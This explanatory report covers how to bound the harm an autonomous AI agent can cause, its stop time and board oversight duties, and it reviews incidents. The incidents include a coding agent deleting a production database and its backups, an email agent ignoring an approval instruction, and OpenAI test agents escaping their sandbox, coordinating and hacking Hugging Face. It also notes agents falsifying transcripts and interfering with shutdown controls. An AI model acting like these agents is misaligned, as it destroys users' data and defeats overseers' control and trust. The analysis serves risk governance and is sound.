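# What boards and regulators ask about the maximum harm an autonomous AI agent can cause before it is stopped

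## What does the question about maximum harm mean?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, with limited human involvement. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a payment interface or a database query. Organisations now let agents pay bills, alter customer records and run code. An agent's maximum harm is the greatest loss it could cause from when it goes wrong until someone or something stops it. Security staff call this its blast radius.

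Surveys of financial firms give some indication of how common agents have become. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and 52% of respondents said they were adopting agentic AI, the industry's name for such systems. More than half of these adopters were still running pilots (29% of respondents), while the rest had gone further (23%). Adoption was higher among fintechs, the younger and digital-first firms, than among traditional institutions (57% to 45%), but nearly all of the difference was in pilots, since 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had gone past that stage. The university's announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "experimenting" with agents, which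 is a more accurate word for the firms still running pilots.

Firms volunteered for the survey and graded themselves. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms less engaged with AI may have stayed away, so the share across the whole industry could well be lower. But the answers are at least nine months old and the field moves quickly, so the share may also have risen since. The centre also cites a survey by the chip maker NVIDIA in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production, close to its own 23%.

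### One task, from request to payment

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model. Suppose a clerk types a request to pay the printing firm's September invoice. A chatbot replies with text, perhaps the steps for making the payment. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the early chatbot as working in a single pass, in which the model takes a question and returns an answer with no feedback from the world in between. The answer has no effect until the clerk acts on it, so if it is wrong, she may notice and ignore it.

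With an agent, the model breaks the request into steps: find the invoice, check it against the order, and pay it. It then produces a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a function and supplies its inputs. Here, the first call requests a search of the invoice folder. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. After a few rounds, the model produces a call to the payment system with a payee, an account number and an amount.

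The payment system has no access to the model's reasoning. It receives a request with a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves an identity to another system. Here the credential proves the agent identity, the account or identifier under which the agent acts and by which other systems recognise it. The payment system checks the credential and looks up the identity's permissions, meaning what the system allows it to do. If the payment falls within those permissions, the money moves. The system therefore processes a sensible instruction and an absurd one in the same way, as long as both have a valid credential and are within the permissions.

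Here a mistake in an agent's text becomes a recorded transaction. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed tool call or a missing observation can disrupt everything an agent does afterwards. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the agent may treat the payment as failed and pay again. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, gives a similar example: an agent working from erroneous model output might duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or act outside its assigned range.

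The accounts agent's reach is everything it can read, change or trigger, directly or through other systems and agents. Its reach is usually wider than its list of permissions. For example, if the agent can edit a spreadsheet that the payroll program reads every night, it can change wages even though nobody gave it access to the payroll program.

A hard limit is a cap on the amount, rate or scope of an agent's actions, enforced by a system outside the agent's control. For example, a rule in the bank's software that rejects transfers above £5,000 is a hard limit. An instruction to the model never to pay more than £5,000 is not, because the model may misread it or an outsider may persuade the model to disregard it. Containment is the set of technical limits that together keep an agent's actions within a stated boundary.

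Stop time is the time from the first harmful action until the agent can no longer act. It includes detecting that something is wrong, deciding to intervene, and revocation, which means cancelling every credential and session through which the agent can act. Most of these terms come from security staff, and financial supervisors have not fully adopted them. The glossary in the Financial Stability Board's draft defines hallucinations and model drift but not identity, credential or permission.

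### The question, stated exactly

The question is how much loss this agent could cause, at most, from its first harmful action until it can no longer act, whatever made it act harmfully.

"Whatever made it" covers many causes. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists unclear instructions that an agent misunderstands, gaps in its information, and reward hacking, in which a system uses a loophole to score well without doing what its makers wanted. Outsiders can also plant instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection) or corrupt the store of information it consults later (memory poisoning). The FSB published its final text in October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB dropped earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that they may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

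A calculation of maximum harm can treat these causes largely as one. An accounts agent uses the same credential and is subject to the same caps whether it pays the wrong firm because it confused two account numbers or pays a fraudster because of a line hidden in a PDF. However, an attacker will look for the most expensive action open to the agent, which an honest mistake will seldom hit on. Anyone who works out a maximum therefore has to assume that an attacker controls the agent, even if hijacking seems unlikely.

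The period for measuring harm starts when the agent acts, because poisoned information can sit unused for weeks and causes no loss until the agent acts on it. The period ends when the agent can no longer act, which may be well after somebody has noticed the trouble. Later losses still count if the agent set them in motion before then, such as through a transfer it scheduled for Friday or a request it passed to another agent that is still running.

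The answer also holds only for a particular date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports, quoting the FSB's final text, that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts. Connecting the accounts agent to the email system changes the maximum harm it can cause, even if no one recalculates it.

The maximum harm an agent can cause depends on whether containment holds. According to CNA, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A list of the actions an agent is permitted to take can therefore leave out some that it is able to take. Fire insurers face this problem with factories, and they commonly estimate one loss assuming the sprinklers work and a larger one assuming they don't. A single figure for an agent's maximum harm means little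 unless readers know whether it was calculated assuming that containment holds.

### Where "blast radius" comes from

In work with explosives, the blast radius is the distance from a charge within which the explosion can injure people or damage structures. People use it to decide where to stand. It depends on the surroundings and the size of the charge, not on how likely the charge is to detonate by accident.

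Engineers who run cloud services, where many customers share the same machines, adopted the phrase for outages. They asked how many customers would lose service if one database failed or one faulty update went out, and they divided each service into separate parts so that a fault in one left the others running. In network security, the phrase came to mean how much an intruder could access with a single stolen password or infected laptop. Security staff limit that access by separating networks and by applying least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs.

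The phrase "blast radius" has since been applied to agents, with a shift in emphasis. Entrust's *Why Agentic AI Expands Blast Radius and How Identity Limits It* (2026) includes what an agent can do as well as what it can see, such as the tickets it can close, the accounts it can modify and the emails it can send. A support agent that can only read a knowledge base has a small radius. If the same agent can also query billing systems and change account settings, the radius includes customer data and revenue. Entrust sells identity security, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and it supports its claim that a compromised agent can be far worse than a compromised employee account with argument rather than measurement. The argument is still reasonable, because a person who has made a mistake tends to stop or ask a colleague, while an agent carries on with its plan until something outside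 it intervenes.

Entrust also describes the radius as how far damage can spread "before anyone notices". That leaves out damage done between detection and shutdown, because an agent can keep making payments until someone cuts it off.

The explosion metaphor also misleads about distance and time. An agent's damage doesn't necessarily weaken with distance, as an explosion's does. The agent may do more harm to a payroll system three connections away than to a spreadsheet it connects to directly. The damage also grows for as long as the agent keeps running, whereas an explosion is over in an instant, so the metaphor has no equivalent of stop time.

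### Maximum loss and expected loss

Risk managers more often work with expected loss, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The maximum is the largest loss that can occur. Suppose an agent loses either nothing or £50,000 in any year. If the chance of losing £50,000 is one in a thousand, the expected loss is £50 a year. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is £5,000 a year. The maximum is £50,000 in both cases.

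Asking about maximum harm is attractive mainly because the answer doesn't depend on probability, and nobody has good probabilities for agents. The Financial Stability Board points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and that some errors may show only once it is running live. Over that many steps, a small uncertainty about the error rate becomes a large one. For example, if a task has 300 steps and errors occur independently, an error rate of one in a thousand per step means that about 26% of tasks contain at least one error, while a rate of one in ten thousand means that about 3% do. A tester needs to watch tens of thousands of steps to tell those two rates apart, and the result may no longer hold when the supplier changes the model. The rate of attacks is even harder to estimate, because fraudsters don't strike at random and will reuse a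 method that worked.

A bound on the loss doesn't require an estimate of how likely the loss is. A shopkeeper who leaves £200 in the till overnight can't lose more than £200 from it, whatever the local burglary rate. Similarly, if the bank rejects every transfer from the accounts agent after the first £5,000 in a day, and someone is certain to cut the agent off within two days, its transfers can't cost more than a few days' allowance. This holds however badly the model behaves, provided that the agent can't control the cap, the cap covers every route by which money can leave, and the agent is in fact certain to be cut off in time.

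The maximum has weaknesses as a guide to decisions. It is the same whether a catastrophe is remote or likely, so an organisation that looked at nothing else might turn down a useful agent with excellent controls because of one very improbable outcome. It covers only a single episode, so an agent that loses £5,000 every month will lose £60,000 in a year without ever exceeding its maximum. It also covers only one agent, although twenty agents on the same model may fail in the same week for the same reason. An organisation still needs some estimate of frequency, however rough, to decide whether an agent is worth running or what insurance against it should cost. The maximum can show whether the organisation would survive if that estimate were wrong.

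### Harm in different units

So far the losses have been in pounds, which is the easy case because money has an obvious unit and an organisation can sometimes get it back. The harm from disclosed records depends on how many people they cover and how sensitive they are (diagnoses are more sensitive than email addresses), and the organisation cannot undo the disclosure. For destroyed data, the useful measure is the amount of work permanently lost, which depends on the age of the last backup that the agent could not also delete. Interrupted service is measured in hours, multiplied by the number of people who were relying on it. The Financial Stability Board warns that a malfunctioning agent can disrupt the databases, systems and other agents connected to it, so those people may be customers of a service that the agent was never meant to touch.

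Converting all this into money and reporting one total requires prices, such as so many pounds per leaked record, and people will dispute those prices long after they have agreed on the count. A total also hides which kinds of harm have a limit. An organisation can have a firm maximum for money but none for disclosure. The £5,000 cap on the accounts agent, for example, does not stop it from emailing every supplier's bank details to a stranger, which it could do even on a day when it pays out nothing.

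Harm to outsiders is the hardest kind to include in a single figure. A supplier whose bank details leak, a patient who misses an appointment because an agent cancelled it, or a company whose servers an agent breaks into had no say in the agent's permissions. Their losses may never appear in the organisation's accounts, or may appear years later as a legal claim. These losses need to be listed separately, in units that suit the harm, such as people affected, systems broken into or days without a service.

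## What harm have agents done before they were stopped?

The table below lists four incidents from 2026, two of which come from ordinary use. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. In February, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director at Meta who researches how to keep AI systems acting as their users intend. Her posts are the main evidence, and TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) quotes them.

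The other two involve agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face described the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside a longer technical report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent also reportedly opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

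| | PocketOS | Yue's inbox | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent was for | Routine coding work in a test environment | Suggesting emails to archive or delete | Solving hacking exercises in isolation | Not clear |
| What it could reach | The live database and its backups | Her main inbox | On paper, a store of software packages; in practice, the internet and other companies' systems | Non-public files; anything further is not clear |
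| What it did | Deleted the database and the backups | Deleted more than 200 emails | Ran code on 41 servers and copied private data and code | Opened the files |
| How long until someone noticed | The deletion was over in nine seconds | She watched it happen | Days for Hugging Face; nine days for OpenAI to suspect its own agents | More than six weeks |
| What stopped it | Nothing | Yue shut down every process on the computer | Many runs ended by themselves; both companies then removed the agents' access | Not clear |
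| What could not be undone | More than 30 hours of disruption | The deletions, unless the mail service had kept copies | The copying of private data and code | The disclosure of the files |

### Two accidents in ordinary use

Crane's agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote that it deleted the company's database and all its volume-level backups (copies of the whole storage volume) with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The deletion took nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates it to 24 April and reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. However, the agent used a root token, a credential with almost unlimited permissions, which also gave it access to the live system.

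Nobody can detect a mistake, decide what to do and cancel a credential in nine seconds. Limiting how many requests the agent could make would not have helped either, because it needed only one. Only a narrower credential, a delay on deletions or a backup stored somewhere else could have reduced the loss. For harm of this kind, the maximum is whatever the agent's credential allows it to do, and how quickly someone can stop the agent hardly matters.

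Reports disagree about how much data PocketOS permanently lost. The company eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described months of wiped consumer data, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". These early reports may have been right when they appeared, but using them to estimate permanent loss would now give the wrong figure.

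The length of the outage is also uncertain. Crane called his post a "30-hour timeline" and wrote it the day after the deletion, so the thirty hours may partly reflect when he wrote it. He also blames his suppliers, Cursor and Railway, and the AI industry at large. That dispute is a reason to want Railway's records before accepting his account of the cause, though not a reason to doubt that the deletion happened.

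At least one other incident closely resembles the PocketOS deletion. AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* is a first-person account of a coding agent that destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. The community's owner noticed when the site went down. Software also caused fast losses before agents existed. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

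Yue's case went more slowly, and she was watching. She had told OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to take no action without her approval. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it began deleting emails. She told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

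She noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent almost immediately, so nearly all the time it took to stop it was spent getting to the computer. She could message the agent from her phone, but a message is only more text for the model to process. If she had been on a train, the agent could have kept working through the inbox.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. The likely cause is the one she suspected, the size of the inbox. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long job fills that space, the agent's software compresses the earlier text to make room. Her instruction to wait, which was never a hard limit, may have been lost in the compression, though nobody has confirmed this. If she is right, weeks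 of good behaviour on a small inbox could not have revealed the fault, because the small inbox never filled the space.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had no legitimate reason to access Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its released products have. The agents ran in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, without internet access or permission to communicate with each other, but they could install software from a shared internal store.

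Containment failed at that shared store. From 8 July, agents used it to get onto the internet and to leave messages for other agents. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. It also counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

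The attack began on Saturday 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and described the internal data the agents reached as limited.

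Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It published its disclosure on 16 July, saying it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI picked up odd activity inside its network. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker by trying to help Hugging Face.

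OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, a team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the software store and took it offline. The next day, responders revoked the agents' credentials after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

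Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The difference between missing a sign and failing to act on it matters when estimating how long it takes to stop an agent. OpenAI's monitoring did raise alarms, and the people who answered them dealt with a compromised server. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, and a faster alarm would not have fixed that.

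The agents were stopped about one day, nine days or 18 days after the attack began, depending on what counts as stopping. The attack tailed off on 12 July, about a day after it began, when large batches of runs ended. METR doesn't know why they ended, and nobody has claimed to have stopped them on purpose. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation on 19 July, and in the first hours of 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It then took until 29 July to find and shut down the last running copy from the same family of models.

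The longer figures are better for calculating a maximum. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys left by earlier agents, whose runs had ended. The keys still worked, and the new agents used them to regain administrator access to the software store. Revoking an agent's access therefore has to include the accounts and keys it has made or found, as well as those its owner gave it.

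The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Most already had the hidden string, but their reasoning logs show they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. An estimate of maximum harm that included only actions useful for the agent's task would have left out the attack.

An estimate for one agent acting alone would also have been too low. METR found that the agents together achieved results that none could have achieved alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk and shared what they learned. OpenAI's limits depended on its assumption that the agents were separate.

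METR's evidence is unusually good for an incident of this kind, but it has gaps. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose the dates they would examine. Those dates left out the earlier incidents in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out how narrow the window was. OpenAI could redact the findings, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents that they call unreliable.

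### Harm that nobody notices for weeks

Unlike the PocketOS incident, the Medicare case took weeks to come to light. The agent reportedly opened the files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the files were opened. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* mentions several disclosures from the same period, including a break-in by AI agents at an Australian government website and agents that targeted the websites of three US federal agencies.

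When an agent only reads a file, the file's owner sees no damage, whereas PocketOS's customers could tell that the rental software had stopped working, and Yue could see her emails disappearing. Detection then depends on someone reviewing logs. Victims have the most reason to look, but they see only a visitor to their website and may not have access to the agent's logs, which the developer usually holds.

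Delays of this length are common. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 cases on 30 October 2026, and that the median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days. This is a poor measure of stop time, because disclosure comes after detection and companies sometimes delay it deliberately to repair a weakness first. The delay does mean that the public record is always out of date, and many incidents from September and October will not be public yet.

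ITWeb reports that OpenAI recently disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, and another in which an agent published a secret access key on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In such cases the harm is done once the data is uploaded, so stopping the agent afterwards can only prevent further uploads.

### How many incidents have there been?

ITWeb also cites the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022. They include deletions of files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. The count is hard to use because ITWeb doesn't give the criteria for including an incident. It could cover every case with a proven loss or just those the editors had time to write up.

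Other collections are much larger. The Orca AI Incident Archive, which the company FlashLabs opened in September 2026, held 354 records from less than two years. But many of them don't involve agents doing damage, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), a Japanese report on the archive. The records include 85 pieces of research and 70 policy developments, and only 127 have confirmed harm. Just 25 fall into the category of agents running out of control, while 55 concern misused credentials, where thieves typically run up usage on somebody else's AI account.

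The archive has 121 records for all of 2025 and 232 for the first nine months of 2026. Agents may well be causing more harm, but there are also more agents, more people are looking for incidents, and the archive's editors are still adding old cases. It isn't possible to tell from the records how much each of these contributed to the increase.

Sources also differ in what they count as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) counts one record per event or campaign, regardless of the number of victims. The Hugging Face intrusion, which involved 700 agents, could therefore count the same as the incident with Yue's inbox. The registry separates cases in which an agent acted from those in which an outsider attacked an AI system or a person acted on its output. Only some of these cases are relevant to maximum harm.

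*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew 950 incidents that seemed to involve agents from two general repositories of AI incidents. After checking each against the original reports, the researchers excluded 255, more than a quarter, for reasons including marketing claims and speculative systems. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) used AI agents to search the web and gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 244 passed verification. In 199 of those, the harm came from an action the agent chose, and the researchers could try to reproduce it without training a model.

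One headline the researchers found blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. A company has some incentive to blame an agent for an employee's mistake. The researchers rebuilt 96 of the incidents in some form, which is better evidence than a headline. However, a successful reconstruction proves only that an agent could have caused the harm in that way.

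### Why the reports can't give a failure rate

None of these collections records how many agents ran without trouble, so none can show how likely an agent is to go wrong. They also miss cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws mostly on public reports, including 21 incidents from Anthropic's documents about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's share reflects how much it publishes at least as much as how its models behave. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

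Digital Trends cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed. The figure is a poor measure of harm because it mixes ordinary safety tests with real breaches, but it suggests that the few hundred public cases are a small and unrepresentative sample.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading this as a failure rate for products, because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, and they found no resulting harm. The Hugging Face incident calls for the same caution, because a retailer's agent won't spend days trying to hack its way out of a sandbox unless it has been given impossible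 hacking exercises. But OpenAI had security staff, monitoring tools and a purpose-built sandbox, which is more than most companies have around an agent that handles invoices.

Even full reports leave out much of what an outsider would need. Manifold found that only 24% of the incidents in its ledger had a full account of the root cause, and only 12% listed the exact model and version. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan had already argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing incident reporting was insufficient for understanding what agents do.

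An agent's own explanation can't reliably show why it caused harm. Crane's agent wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, and OpenClaw told Yue that she was right to be upset. A model generates such text in the same way as any other answer, so it may have no connection with what caused the deletions. Logs are better evidence, but they can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

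These gaps matter less for estimating the maximum harm than for estimating how often harm occurs, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that an outcome is possible, however unusual it was. But the loss in that case is only a lower bound on the maximum, since it could have been larger in other circumstances. PocketOS recovered its data, Yue was near her computer, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents stopped on 12 July for reasons nobody has explained.

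## What do boards ask, and why does it fall to them?

An engineer can work out that a company's accounts agent could lose £15,000 before anyone stops it. She has no authority to decide whether that loss is acceptable, because the money isn't hers and she won't answer to the shareholders if it is lost. Boards of directors make that decision by setting a risk appetite, the amount and kind of loss they have said the organisation will accept.

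The Australian Institute of Company Directors wrote *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) with the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre. The guide suggests that a board may want different risk appetites for different uses, such as one for systems that write text and another for agents. It lists a documented risk appetite for the tasks agents may perform as one of the common controls on them. According to Freas, Werry and Simon in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, the Financial Stability Board's June draft also called for a defined AI risk appetite.

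Damle (2025), in *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*, calls it short-sighted to leave agents to the technology department, because the risks also involve legal, privacy and compliance staff. If the accounts agent leaks suppliers' bank details, for example, the loss includes legal claims and suppliers who leave, and the technology department cannot estimate either.

Company law also expects directors to oversee serious risks, but how much it demands depends on where the company is and what it does.

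### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed directors' duty of oversight since the Caremark case of 1996. Shareholders enforce it through a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) gives the test from a later case, Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors may be liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

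In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. A listeria outbreak linked to its products had killed three people in 2015. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only one kind of food. Yet the board had no committee for food safety and no process for managers to report on it, and the minutes showed no discussion of it, even while managers were receiving positive listeria test results.

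Boeing's directors have faced such claims twice, with different results. In 2021, the court allowed a claim over the 737 MAX crashes. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) notes that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. The case ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). The board also created a safety committee and made other reforms in response to the crashes. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of another Boeing jet in mid-air, and shareholders sued again. The court dismissed the second claim on 13 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 95 pages of the complaint described routine reports to the board. In the court's view, the board had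 robust reporting and had used its business judgement about the risks.

Delaware law therefore gives directors a strong reason to ask about agents that could ruin the business, but a much weaker reason to insist on a good answer. If a payments company's board had never heard of the agents that move its customers' money, it would resemble Blue Bell's board. If management told it in a quarterly slide that the agents follow least privilege, it would probably be safe from a Caremark claim, even though it would have learned very little.

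Even an alarming figure might not change this. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, and a maximum-harm figure describes only a possible loss. A report that staff had twice tried and failed to stop an agent would come closer to meeting that standard.

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A derivative suit against the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, concerns AI but is in federal court in California. The suit alleges that the company misled the public and unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. A ruling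 on those allegations would not settle who is responsible for what an agent does.

Courts may also have to consider where a board's information comes from. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and spot anomalies. The reports directors receive about one AI system may therefore depend on another.

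### Named managers in the UK

The UK makes named people accountable, but only in financial services. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager answers for a defined part of the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority can act against managers who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The regulators don't have to show bad faith, so a manager who sincerely thought that "we follow least privilege" was a sufficient answer might face action in the UK but not in Delaware.

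The regime has no post specifically for AI. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a recruiter's guide, describes the regulator's decision not to create one as settled. At a bank, the senior manager responsible for payments would also be responsible for an agent that makes them. The Mills Review, a study of AI's effect on British financial services, would keep this arrangement but says it must evolve. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, say the regime never required managers to do everything personally, so work done by an agent fits into it fairly easily.

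It is harder to say what counts as reasonable steps. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The committee's report quotes an FCA official, David Geale, as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a June article by the software vendor Aveni, says that the FCA had told managers they were responsible without telling them what that required.

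It is less clear than in Delaware whether anyone has yet tested the rule on an AI agent, because the FCA seldom announces an investigation before finishing it.

Australia combines features of both systems. Directors of any kind of company there owe a duty of reasonable care and diligence, and the corporate regulator has said this duty covers adopting and using AI, according to AICD's guide.

### Seven questions and two kinds of answer

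Several guides for directors include questions about agents. *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (Touhill, 2026), written for the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) in the United States, asks how the company manages its agents' identities and how it tests this. AICD's guide asks who is accountable for AI and what controls exist for agents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the consultancy Thoughtworks urged boards to find out what their agents are authorised to do, and whether and how the organisation can stop them.

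The table below applies such questions to the company with the accounts agent, along with one about what the company can undo, which mattered greatly to PocketOS. All the figures are invented.

| Question | An answer that doesn't help | An answer that does |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents do we run? | "We keep an AI register." | "We know of 41. Six can move money or delete records. Last month's search found three that nobody had registered." |
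| Who owns each one? | "The AI committee." | "The head of accounts owns the accounts agent and must approve any new tool for it." |
| What is the worst it could do? | "We follow least privilege." | "It could lose £15,000 if the bank's daily cap holds and we stop it within two days. If the cap fails, it could lose the £400,000 in the account. It could also email out 3,000 suppliers' bank details." |
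| What can we undo? | "We have backups." | "We can restore the invoice records to last night's version. We probably can't recover payments, and we can't recover leaked bank details." |
| Who can stop it, and how fast? | "There is a kill switch." | "Two people can cancel its credentials. It takes them 20 minutes in office hours and up to two days over a long weekend." |
| When did we last test that? | "We test our controls regularly." | "On 3 September. It took 25 minutes, and a payment that the agent had already scheduled still went out." |
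| Who checked? | "The team is confident." | "Internal audit ran the test and confirmed the cap with the bank." |

AICD's guide recommends a register of approved systems, but even a complete one would leave out any agent an employee set up without asking. Bernhardt (2026), in *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents*, calls such unsanctioned agents a critical blind spot for boards. The useful answer in the table therefore includes the result of a search for them.

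Thoughtworks wants a "designated principal" for every agent in live use and says that the accountable party cannot be a committee, a vendor or the model. A committee is also an impractical owner because it may meet once a month, while an agent can get a new tool in an afternoon.

"We follow least privilege" is the most tempting of the unhelpful answers because it may well be true. Least privilege removes unnecessary permissions, but it doesn't establish how much harm an agent can do with the necessary ones. The accounts agent, for example, needs permission to pay suppliers, and that permission also lets it pay a fraudster who has got onto the supplier list.

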